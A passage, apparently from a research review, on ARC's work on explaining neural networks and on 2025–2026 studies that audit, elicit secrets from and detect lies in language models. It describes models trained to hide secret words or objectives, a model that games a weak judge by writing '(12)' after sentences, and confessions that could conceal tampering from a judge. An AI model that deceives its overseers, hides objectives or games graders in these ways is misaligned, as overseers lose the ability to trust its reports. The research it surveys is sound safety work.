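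The map also includes a relative of anomaly detection called safe distillation, which the Alignment Research Center's *Research update* (2024) explains. Suppose developers trust a slow model and have trained a fast one to do the same job. They look for an explanation of why the two agree on ordinary inputs. When a strange input arrives, they run only the fast model, then use its activations and the explanation to predict the slow model's answer. If the usual reason for agreement no longer applies, this prediction can differ from the fast model's answer, which would give the developers both a warning and a better answer. The method requires a trusted model, which the SmartVault's owner doesn't have.

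### Measuring an explanation in bits

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) starts from an experiment in which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small network to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. A proof that checks every input gives the best bound but is very long. The shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length.

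The bounds still got worse as the proofs got shorter. A proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts of the network, including interactions that hardly matter. ARC's heuristic explanation of the same network estimated these effects instead of bounding them, and came much closer to the true accuracy.

To compare one explanation with another, ARC proposed surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and three in a row carry 3. The score for an explanation is

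total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first part counts how many things in the explanation just happened to work out. Lower totals are better.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates. A final OR gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

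| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as likely to be "false" as "true", so each adds 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs "true" for three of the four combinations of its inputs, which reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits per output. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND adds 1 bit to the total.

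The NOT gates in the two halves also match up. At each of the eight inputs, a NOT appears in one half but not the other. At each of the seven later pairs of connections, it appears in both or in neither. Specifying these 15 matches takes 15 bits. The matches make the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between the halves starts at −1 and halves at each of three layers, because the AND and OR gates still look random. By the last gate it is −0.125, which raises that gate's chance of outputting "true" from 0.75 to 0.78125 and saves only slightly more than 15 bits.

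It becomes useful with the last observation, that every AND in one half has an OR in the same place in the other. "A and B" is false exactly when "not A or not B" is true, so one half always gives the opposite of the other, and the final OR always receives a "true". This observation takes 7 more bits and leaves no surprise. ARC had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and copying it in negated form, so it expected no better explanation to exist.

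The final explanation is also a proof, but a good explanation need not be one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash, a function designed to give random-looking outputs, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating the output as random. Under the same method, a list of the facts a network has memorised is a good enough explanation unless another explanation has a lower total.

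Total surprise also gave ARC a quantity that gradient descent could lower in its planned search for explanations. But the totals depend on assumptions about what a typical circuit looks like. Counting 1 bit for the OR gate assumes that each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. ARC accepted that this assumption was somewhat arbitrary and that it had no general rule for choosing one. A critic of ARC's map also objected that the method scores explanations but doesn't supply them. For example, ARC had not suggested which parts of an image network to treat as independent when the network recognises the texture of a cat's fur.

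### Unpredictable errors

Meanwhile, ARC was trying to define the estimator that would turn arguments into a best guess. Two properties it had proposed in 2022 had held up well: the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and estimates should respect proofs. But some estimators with both properties still behaved unreasonably, so *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* looked for another.

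The paper's running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given an argument that the first digit is 5, the estimate rises to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. An argument that the second digit is 4 brings it back to 90. With arguments for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

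Before seeing the second digit, the estimator should not be able to predict which way that digit will move its estimate. If it could, it should have moved already. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The paper's "iterated estimation" property is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example, let Π′ contain only the first digit and Π the first two. The left side is the estimate, given only the first digit, of the estimator's output given the first two. Both sides should be 90.5.

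An estimator might satisfy this equation trivially, by recognising any question about its own later estimates and returning its current estimate. The equation is also awkward to use when designing an estimator, because even its simplest case requires the estimator to reason about its own code.

Christiano, Hilton and their co-authors therefore tried a property called accuracy, which concerns averages over many problems. For a clue X that is easy to compute, it requires

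𝔼[(Y − G(Y | Π)) × X] = 0.

If the errors tended to rise with X, adding a small multiple of X to every estimate would improve the estimates. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers that average zero. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, which rises with c₁, so adding a small multiple of c₁ would improve it.

Accuracy was hard to achieve on two problems. The first was to find the average product of several related random quantities that follow bell curves and average zero. The exact answer is a sum with one term for every way of pairing up the quantities, which means more than 650 million terms for twenty quantities. Some large parts of this sum are easy to calculate, so they are natural clues to the total. But the researchers showed that finding the right weights for combining such partial sums can be intractable, and they suspected that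 no other efficient way of combining them would be accurate either.

The second problem was the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of every product that takes one entry from each row and column. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Presuming independence in different ways gives three quick estimates, which for a 2×2 matrix are half the product of the row sums, half the product of the column sums, and an eighth of the square of the sum of all the entries.

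Linear regression can combine the estimates, using the weights that give the smallest average squared error. If the entries are independent standard normal numbers, the weights for this size are 0.8 for the row and column estimates and −0.4 for the estimate from the total. Another way is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the estimate from the total.

| Matrix | True permanent | From rows | From columns | From total | Regression | Multiply and divide |
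|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (3, 4) | 10 | 10.5 | 12 | 12.5 | 13 | 10.08 |
| (1, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.05 | 0 |

Regression has the accuracy property, but in the second row it gives a negative answer for a matrix with no negative entries, where the true value cannot be negative. The last method gives sensible answers here and never gives a negative answer for such matrices, but it lacks the accuracy property for every natural source of matrices. Christiano and his co-authors concluded that accuracy was the wrong property and left open what should replace it.

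By then ARC had mostly moved to a different approach, activation modelling. The idea was to learn a statistical description of the values inside a network and use it to answer questions about the network, instead of feeding arguments to an estimator one by one. ARC saw this as another way of looking at the same problem.

### Estimating rare outputs

Low probability estimation was a way to test these ideas on a problem with measurable answers. In the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC had already suggested adapting an explanation to focus on rare events, using an objective other than total surprise.

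Running a model on a thousand random inputs will usually not reveal a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. The failure may still matter if the model will handle billions of requests, or if someone searches for the input that triggers it. To check for deceptive alignment, developers could define a source of inputs broad enough to include, with some small probability, every possible sign that training is over, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on them.

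Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this with three small language models, which had one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. For each kind, they estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies, and picked tokens that the model chose between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

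Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new source q that produces the target more often than the original source p. Importance sampling corrects for the change of source by weighting each success by p(x)/q(x), where x is the input. For example, a success on an input that q makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a success. One method adjusted the odds of each token separately. The other moved through possible inputs by replacing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that together produced the target.

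The other two methods used the model's internal values and did not search for inputs that produced the target. The simpler one recorded how far the target's score fell below the highest score, and assumed that this gap followed a bell curve. The more ambitious one, quadratic logit decomposition, used the presumption of independence. It split the model's last activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combined the first part from each input with the second part from every other input. This turned 65,000 real samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of artificial samples that would produce the target token.

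If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, partly because many raw estimates were zero. The table gives the average penalties. Its first row shows the best constant guess, which stands in for ordinary random sampling because that would almost never find the target.

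| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, one replacement at a time | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best. Quadratic logit decomposition and the bell-curve method both beat the constant guess, though the bell-curve method only barely did. Many more samples improved quadratic logit decomposition up to a point, but it still did worse than importance sampling. The two parts of the activations were uncorrelated but not independent, and extra samples could not correct that.

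Wu and Hilton nevertheless wanted better versions of the methods that had performed worse, which estimate the probability from the model's activations. Importance sampling has to find an input that produces the rare output. If a model computed the hash function SHA-256, nobody could find an input for a chosen output, but it would still be easy to estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random. Developers also want to make bad outputs rarer. With importance sampling, they would have to find inputs that cause bad outputs and train on them, which they already do. An estimate based on activations could let them train the model to make bad outputs less likely without finding any such inputs.

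These arguments concern models much harder to search than the ones in the experiment. The experiment also used texts whose tokens were chosen independently, and its outputs were one token long, so a developer could simply block them. Realistic failures would probably involve long outputs or a series of actions.

Later work found faults in both approaches. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest targets, so its estimate falls to zero. Removing correlations between activations leaves other kinds of dependence, which mostly make the estimates too high. The paper proposes breaking a rare event into a chain of more likely steps and multiplying their probabilities. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion.

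### The no-coincidence conjecture

All this work assumed that explanations for networks' behavior exist. ARC based this assumption on a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that every "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimals of π instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for the cause even if they could not prove anything about it.

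In February 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n bits going in and 3n coming out. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a verifier V, an algorithm that receives C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time (no longer than some fixed power of the input's size), such that:

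- for every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is roughly e to the power −2ⁿ. With n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance, so one would expect about a thousand such outputs. The probability of getting none is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

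Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones, and the advice could be a note that the circuit does this. ARC in effect conjectures that every circuit with property P has some such structure, and that a short piece of advice is enough for an efficient checker to recognize it.

The verifier may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks property P. ARC estimates that a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern has about a 37% chance of having P. The verifier has to accept every such circuit that has P, so advice that points out the untouched bits should be enough. This makes the advice more like a heuristic argument than a proof. Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that short proofs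 always exist for a huge class of statements that seem to lack them. ARC and most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false.

An earlier ARC version used circuits that always output 1. One fault was that a verifier could ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs, which would not explain why it always outputs 1. In the reversible version, hits are too rare for random tests to find when n is large. An even earlier version was about explaining why a graph had far too many triangles. ARC proved that version, but for a reason it found relatively uninteresting.

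In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC reported that the small circuits with property P it had generated at random had very obvious structure. Nobody knows whether larger circuits do too, and many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter argued that most true statements about arbitrary programs have no explanation shorter than checking them. Jacob Hilton replied that ordinary luck needs no explanation. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance, about ten will come true. The principle covers only coincidences so unlikely that the number of candidates can't explain them, and property P is meant to be unlikely enough that no circuit should have it by luck.

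A trained language model predicts text far better than a random network of the same size. ARC treats this as a similar coincidence and infers that the model's structure must explain it. ARC wrote that if the conjecture proved false, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Even if true, the conjecture would not be enough for ELK, because it guarantees that good advice exists but gives no way to find it. Part of a language model's success comes from facts about its data, such as "Obama" usually following "Barack", and ARC expected that those facts would have to be learned as part of the explanation too.

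The computational no-coincidence conjecture appears to remain open, although AI systems settled many open problems in 2026. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. In that version, the share of circuits without property P that the verifier never accepts could be as close to 100% as one likes, although checking might take exponentially longer as the share approached 100%. The post's author was inclined to think the conjecture false, but pointed out that refuting it would also prove that P ≠ NP. Whether P equals NP is one of the most famous problems in computer science, and Quanta Magazine still described it as open in December 2026.

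ARC thought that the conjecture, if true, probably could not be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. ARC still considered it realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works.

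## Honesty and auditing research, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 several groups outside ARC began training language models to hide information and then testing ways to elicit it. Because the researchers had planted the secret, they could tell whether a method had found it. The hardest cases of ELK involve facts that nobody can check, so these experiments test an easier problem.

### Models with a planted secret

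Cywiński and colleagues trained 20 models to play a version of the board game Taboo, each with its own secret word. A model gives hints about its word but never says it or confirms a correct guess. The training conversations contained only hints and wrong guesses, never the word itself, so the model had to infer the word to give good hints.

Some of the methods they compared used only what the model wrote. In one, they wrote the start of the model's answer ("My secret word is...") and let the model finish the sentence. Other methods read the model's activations. The logit lens takes the network's last step, which turns activations into a prediction of the next word, and applies it to an earlier layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features often match recognisable concepts. The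 table shows how often each method found the word at least once in ten tries.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Starting the model's answer, before any play | 15% |
| Starting the model's answer, after three turns of play | 70% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, top guess | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five guesses | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top guess | 35% |
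| Sparse autoencoder, top five guesses | 55% |

Cywiński and colleagues gave little weight to the 95%, because a model with a harmful objective would be unlikely to reveal clues about it. Their paper cites ARC's 2021 report as a source of proposed methods that still needed testing.

Later in 2025 Cywiński and colleagues added two models whose secrets are harder to guess from ordinary conversation. One obeys an instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text, but never reveals what the instruction says. The other is the model that gives advice suited to the user's gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. A smaller model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for, given the output of one extraction method, and asked to guess the secret.

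Writing the start of the model's answer for it worked over 90% of the time on both new secrets. So did having the model write the user's next message, perhaps because it had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. Methods that read the model's activations also helped the auditor, but less. The researchers' explanation is that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret may not show up in the activations. ARC's predictor could not avoid using its knowledge in this way, because its forecasts depend on that knowledge.

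An earlier draft reported much better results for the activation methods on Taboo. The researchers realised that training on a narrow set of conversations had biased the activations towards the secret word. After they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, almost no method worked on the Taboo models when the auditor asked for the secret directly. The earlier paper does not mention adding unrelated chat, so its figures for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder may also be too high.

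The second paper does not cite ARC's report, although "secret knowledge" sounds like "latent knowledge". *MechELK* (2026) uses the ELK name for knowledge that a model holds but does not put in its answers. Its method looks for activations that carry a fact, checks that they affect the model's behaviour, and then alters them to elicit the fact. It identified such knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Someone must know the right answer to score the model's as wrong, so this too is a test on facts people can check.

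### Hidden objectives and natural secrets

A model can also hide its objective. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model with the concealed objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which stand in for human approval, and used it to study how well audits work. By July 2025 the company had built AI agents that could carry out audits themselves and that uncovered hidden goals in tests. Its AuditBench, released in March 2026, contains 56 models with implanted behaviours for auditors to find.

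These audits are more relevant to deceptive alignment than to the SmartVault problem, because they look for the model's objective, while the vault's owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. The auditors' success is easy to score only because Anthropic chose the objective. An objective that arose by accident during training might be stored quite differently, and nobody would know the right answer to check the auditors' findings against.

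A team that included Marks and Nanda (2026) studied Qwen3, a family of Chinese models trained to censor politically sensitive topics. These models often give false answers about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge and are suppressing it. This concealment is more natural than a secret word planted by researchers, and people can still check the answers against the historical record.

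### Training models to confess

Developers could also train the model to be honest when asked. In November 2025, Anthropic compared ways of doing this in five settings where models say things they believe to be false. According to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. The researchers also tried to train the model to always be honest in a specially marked part of its output, but this worked no better than making the assistant more honest in general.

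It is unclear what such training changes. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment that trained a model on reasoning about an author's gender that ended in either the true answer or a false one. Both kinds of training changed the model's answers to questions about Chinese censorship by the same amount. If the model had a general tendency towards honesty that training could strengthen, one would expect the true answers to have a different effect from the false ones.

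In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. They wanted the models to admit to hidden objectives as well.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a larger-scale version. After GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, it receives a further prompt to write a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheats on a task can keep that reward and earn another for admitting it cheated.

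Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time on average. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its length. The judge graded the letters less accurately as training went on, but the confessions improved until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

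Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might easily fool a judge with its answer but not fool the same judge with its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Cheating then earns more reward than trying to solve the task. If the model falsely denies cheating in its confession, it might again fool the judge half the time. But if it admits cheating, it can prove it by pointing to the trick. Confessing earns more reward than lying if the judge accepts that proof more than half the time.

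The training's effect on honesty is less certain. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in later discussion that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well before this training, and they found no deliberate omissions among its failures at that stage. In the follow-up, the trained model was more likely to say outright that it had broken an instruction, when before it might only have said it was unsure. That could come from more thorough checking. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the confessions seemed to get worse, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but not why.

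### The human simulator in the confessional

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the follow-up mentions ELK, but readers made the connection at once in the comments on the post by Barak and colleagues. One critic called confessions mostly a rediscovery of the starting point of ARC's 2022 contest. Another described a model that has tampered with a measurement in a way that a person would not notice. When asked to confess, the model could act as a human simulator and report that everything is fine, and that answer would be as hard to check as the original work.

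With the commenter's numbers, OpenAI's argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the confession as inaccurate. A model that mentions only a few minor faults gets full marks 99.9% of the time, while one that admits the tampering gets them 95% of the time, so training favours the model that hides it. The argument for confessions depends on the judge having a decent chance of catching a lie, and that chance is smallest in the cases ARC cared about.

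OpenAI's researchers replied that they were exploring judges with more computing time than the model being judged, and heavy penalties for confessions that left out tampering. They also thought honesty in confessions could become a reflex, much as one could train a model always to put an exclamation mark after the word "apple". To hide something, a model would then have to trick itself into an inaccurate confession. The researchers did not know how to prevent that, but thought it would be significant progress if models could hide things only in this way.

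Another commenter suggested planting subtle opportunities to cheat. Developers would know about these in advance, so they could reward honest reports of tricks that a judge would otherwise miss. This is close to the report's proposal that a trusted person tamper with the vault and then label what happened. It has the same weakness, because the model has to extend honest reporting from tricks people know about to tricks they don't.

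A more hopeful argument was that language models can already play an honest character after pretraining, and confession training only has to strengthen it. A few wrong labels would then do little harm. One reply was that the errors in ELK always favour the human simulator, rather than being random, so a model would have to start out strongly favouring honesty. OpenAI's experiments do not settle this, because people or a stronger model could check the misbehaviour in them.

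### Activation oracles

ARC's reporter was supposed to read another model's internal state, whereas a confessing model reports on itself in words. The closest current equivalent to ARC's reporter is the activation oracle, which *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents as an extension of LatentQA, earlier work that used language models to answer questions about activations. The oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to take the original's activations as input along with a question in ordinary language, such as what word the original is hiding.

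In the standard training, the oracle answers questions about a set of conversations, performs yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicts the text just before or after a group of activations. All the training answers come from material the researchers already have, much as ARC's reporter could learn only from scenes people understood. The researchers hope the oracle will then read out information that is in the activations but not in the text. *Activation Oracles* tests this on a model with a secret word and on models that became misaligned through fine-tuning. The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models. Users only have to ask the oracle a question, whereas earlier methods had to be adapted to each task.

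But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might get the right answer by using the activations to reconstruct the surrounding text, and then answering from the text alone. In the SmartVault case, such an oracle might reconstruct the footage and answer from that, which would make it a human simulator even though it had read the predictor's activations. Tests where the text already gives away the answer could not distinguish it from an oracle that reads what the model knows.

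The same paper lists invented details and vague answers among the other problems, and suggests partial remedies such as better conversations and activations from several layers at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can leave an oracle unable to report a particular concept, even though the activations may still contain it. Tampering is therefore still possible when an oracle reports nothing unusual.

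Researchers already use oracles on questions that are hard to answer any other way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated or is in real use. The researchers took activations from three depths in the network and presented the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured the later one. Checking the oracle's answer would require an independent way of knowing what the model believed.

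### What does a model believe?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception is a lack of clearly labelled examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to get something. Testing a detector for this requires examples that are definitely deceptive and examples that are definitely honest, and they think researchers have too few of either. They cite Christiano's 2021 work among the reasons for wanting such detectors.

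One difficulty is that a model may mislead by reflex, as a stick insect fools predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be doing this, and so may the quirky models that made mistakes for Bob. A detector that catches these models might not catch one that lies as part of a plan.

A model may also say false things because it is role-playing. In one test, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included stage directions in which the agent snaps to attention before giving a false assurance. The model seems to have treated the prompt as fiction, so it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

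A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was different. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was a false but honest answer, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would be training the detector on a wrong label.

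Smith and colleagues count a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict what the system does. This works well for animals because we have a good idea of what they want. If a dog walks past a bowl of food, for example, it probably hasn't noticed the food. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. A chatbot may also do nothing except talk, so training it to hide a belief removes much of the evidence that it has one. The secret-gender model partly avoids this problem because its advice reveals what it denies knowing. Smith and colleagues thought this was a promising direction, though the model might still be playing a role.

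ARC's vault example is easier in this respect, because a correct forecast is evidence of what the predictor knows. No similar evidence shows whether a chatbot trained to say that the sky is green secretly believes it is blue.

In *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of models trained to lie or hide something. For most, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The models' creators had checked that the behaviour appeared, but usually not that a consistent belief lay behind it. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the reasoning the models write out before answering. Smith and colleagues had warned about relying on such evidence alone, because a detector might learn to spot deception only when the model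 spells it out.

Even with reliable labels, a deception detector needs a signal in the model's activations. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. The program may have no internal feature for the attack, because it finds each move through a separate search. Deception could likewise be a pattern in behaviour without a common internal cause. ARC's worst case also included the possibility that a model might have no internal feature for the diamond.

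### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

Recent detectors do well on the kinds of lies they were trained on. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. They first asked a model a question neutrally, then put the model under pressure and looked for answers that contradicted the first. In one setting, they told a chess model that it would be shut down if it played too well. A judge model, GPT-5, reviewed the candidates and changed about a quarter of the labels.

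The researchers then fine-tuned models on half the types of lie to say whether they had lied. On the scale used for the quirky models, where guessing gives 0.5, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but the score reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Detectors mostly carried over between lies that looked alike, such as two forms of claimed inability.

Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked directly. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, models trained to lie could also often identify their own lies when asked separately, scoring 0.82 to 0.88. These results are encouraging for current models, but they depend on the model answering the second question honestly.

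Some failures may not be failures of honesty. In one setting, Hopkins and colleagues put a star beside the correct option in several worked examples, then starred a wrong option in a new question. Models often chose the starred option and justified it with facts about the subject, without mentioning the star. The part of the network that produced the explanation may have had no information about why the model chose that answer. In that case, even a perfectly honest reporter could not have mentioned the star, and ARC would not count the omission as a failure. The study does not mention ELK.

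Linear probes have trouble with unfamiliar lies too. In a lie-detection contest described in EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, all five probes tested gave reversed results on at least one new dataset, rating honest answers as more suspicious than lies. One entry instead used a trusted judge model's knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect model's. This is sensible when the lie is about a checkable fact, but it would not help the owner of the SmartVault, because the judge would be given the same faked footage.

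## Estimating behaviour without sampling, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 ARC adopted the testable goal of predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. ARC had wanted estimates based on explanations since 2022 but had no standard for deciding when one was good enough.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, motivates the goal with a simple safety scheme. Developers build a detector, perhaps from existing language models, that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They search for kinds of input that often lead to catastrophic outputs, and train the model to produce fewer such outputs. ARC saw two main faults in this scheme. A model cleverer than the detector could fool it. Even with a perfect detector, developers would need to know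 how often catastrophes happen, and when catastrophes are rare, random testing is a very slow way to find out. The goal addresses only the second fault.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when an output meets three conditions, and one output in a million meets each condition. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of an alarm is

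10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this chance by waiting for alarms would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million, a million for each. The second method is accurate only if the conditions are independent. If the same inputs met all three, the true chance would be one in a million, and the estimate would be a trillion times too low.

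As in ARC's earlier plans, an algorithm would use this knowledge of the structure, and people would not have to understand it.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls the belief behind this work the matching sampling principle (MSP). In its average-case form, the principle is that for any architecture (a network's layout, apart from its weights) and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator should do at least as well as random sampling, on average over networks with random weights. The estimator needs no advice because random weights contain no structure for advice to describe.

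Trained weights do contain structure, so the other form of the principle allows an explanation. Write θ for the weights, π for the explanation and M for the architecture. The network's input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has a π no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every error tolerance ε:

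- G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times;
- 𝔼_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼ₓ[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × 𝔼_c[Varₓ(M_θ(c, x))];
- G is mechanistic.

The right side of the inequality is the average squared error from running the network on 1/ε² random inputs. If ε = 0.01, G has to do as well as 10,000 runs. The context stops the explanation from simply stating the answer, because it is chosen at random after the explanation is fixed, and there are usually far too many possible contexts to list an answer for each.

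An explanation that nobody can find would be useless, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. A second algorithm follows the training, including its random choices, and builds the explanation as the network develops. This algorithm may take at most a fixed multiple of the training time. ARC would consider doubling the cost of training well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour, even for a single part of the network. ARC's Michael Winer illustrates the rule with the task of estimating the average of a function λ over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion). To find λ(i), count the prime factors of i, including repeats. An even count gives +1 and an odd count gives −1. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1.

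Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and the values add up to 40. A sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers behave the same way. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's value is no guide to another's. It therefore divides 40 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004. It can still choose the 1,000 numbers at random, as long as it does not treat them as representative.

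Mathematicians can prove the first of these assumptions. Winer says the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. ARC does not need every such assumption to be true. In line with its no-coincidence principle, it argues that when an assumption fails, it fails for a reason, and that advice could correct the estimate.

The case for competing with sampling is similar. A simple estimate might predict that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, when it really does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. If the cause is that different gates share inputs, an explanation can include this fact. If instead only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation only has to identify those bits, and the estimator can check all the combinations.

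With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would check half the combinations and treat the rest as evenly split. Its squared error would be about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. Because of cases like this, ARC hopes only to match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

### Cumulant propagation

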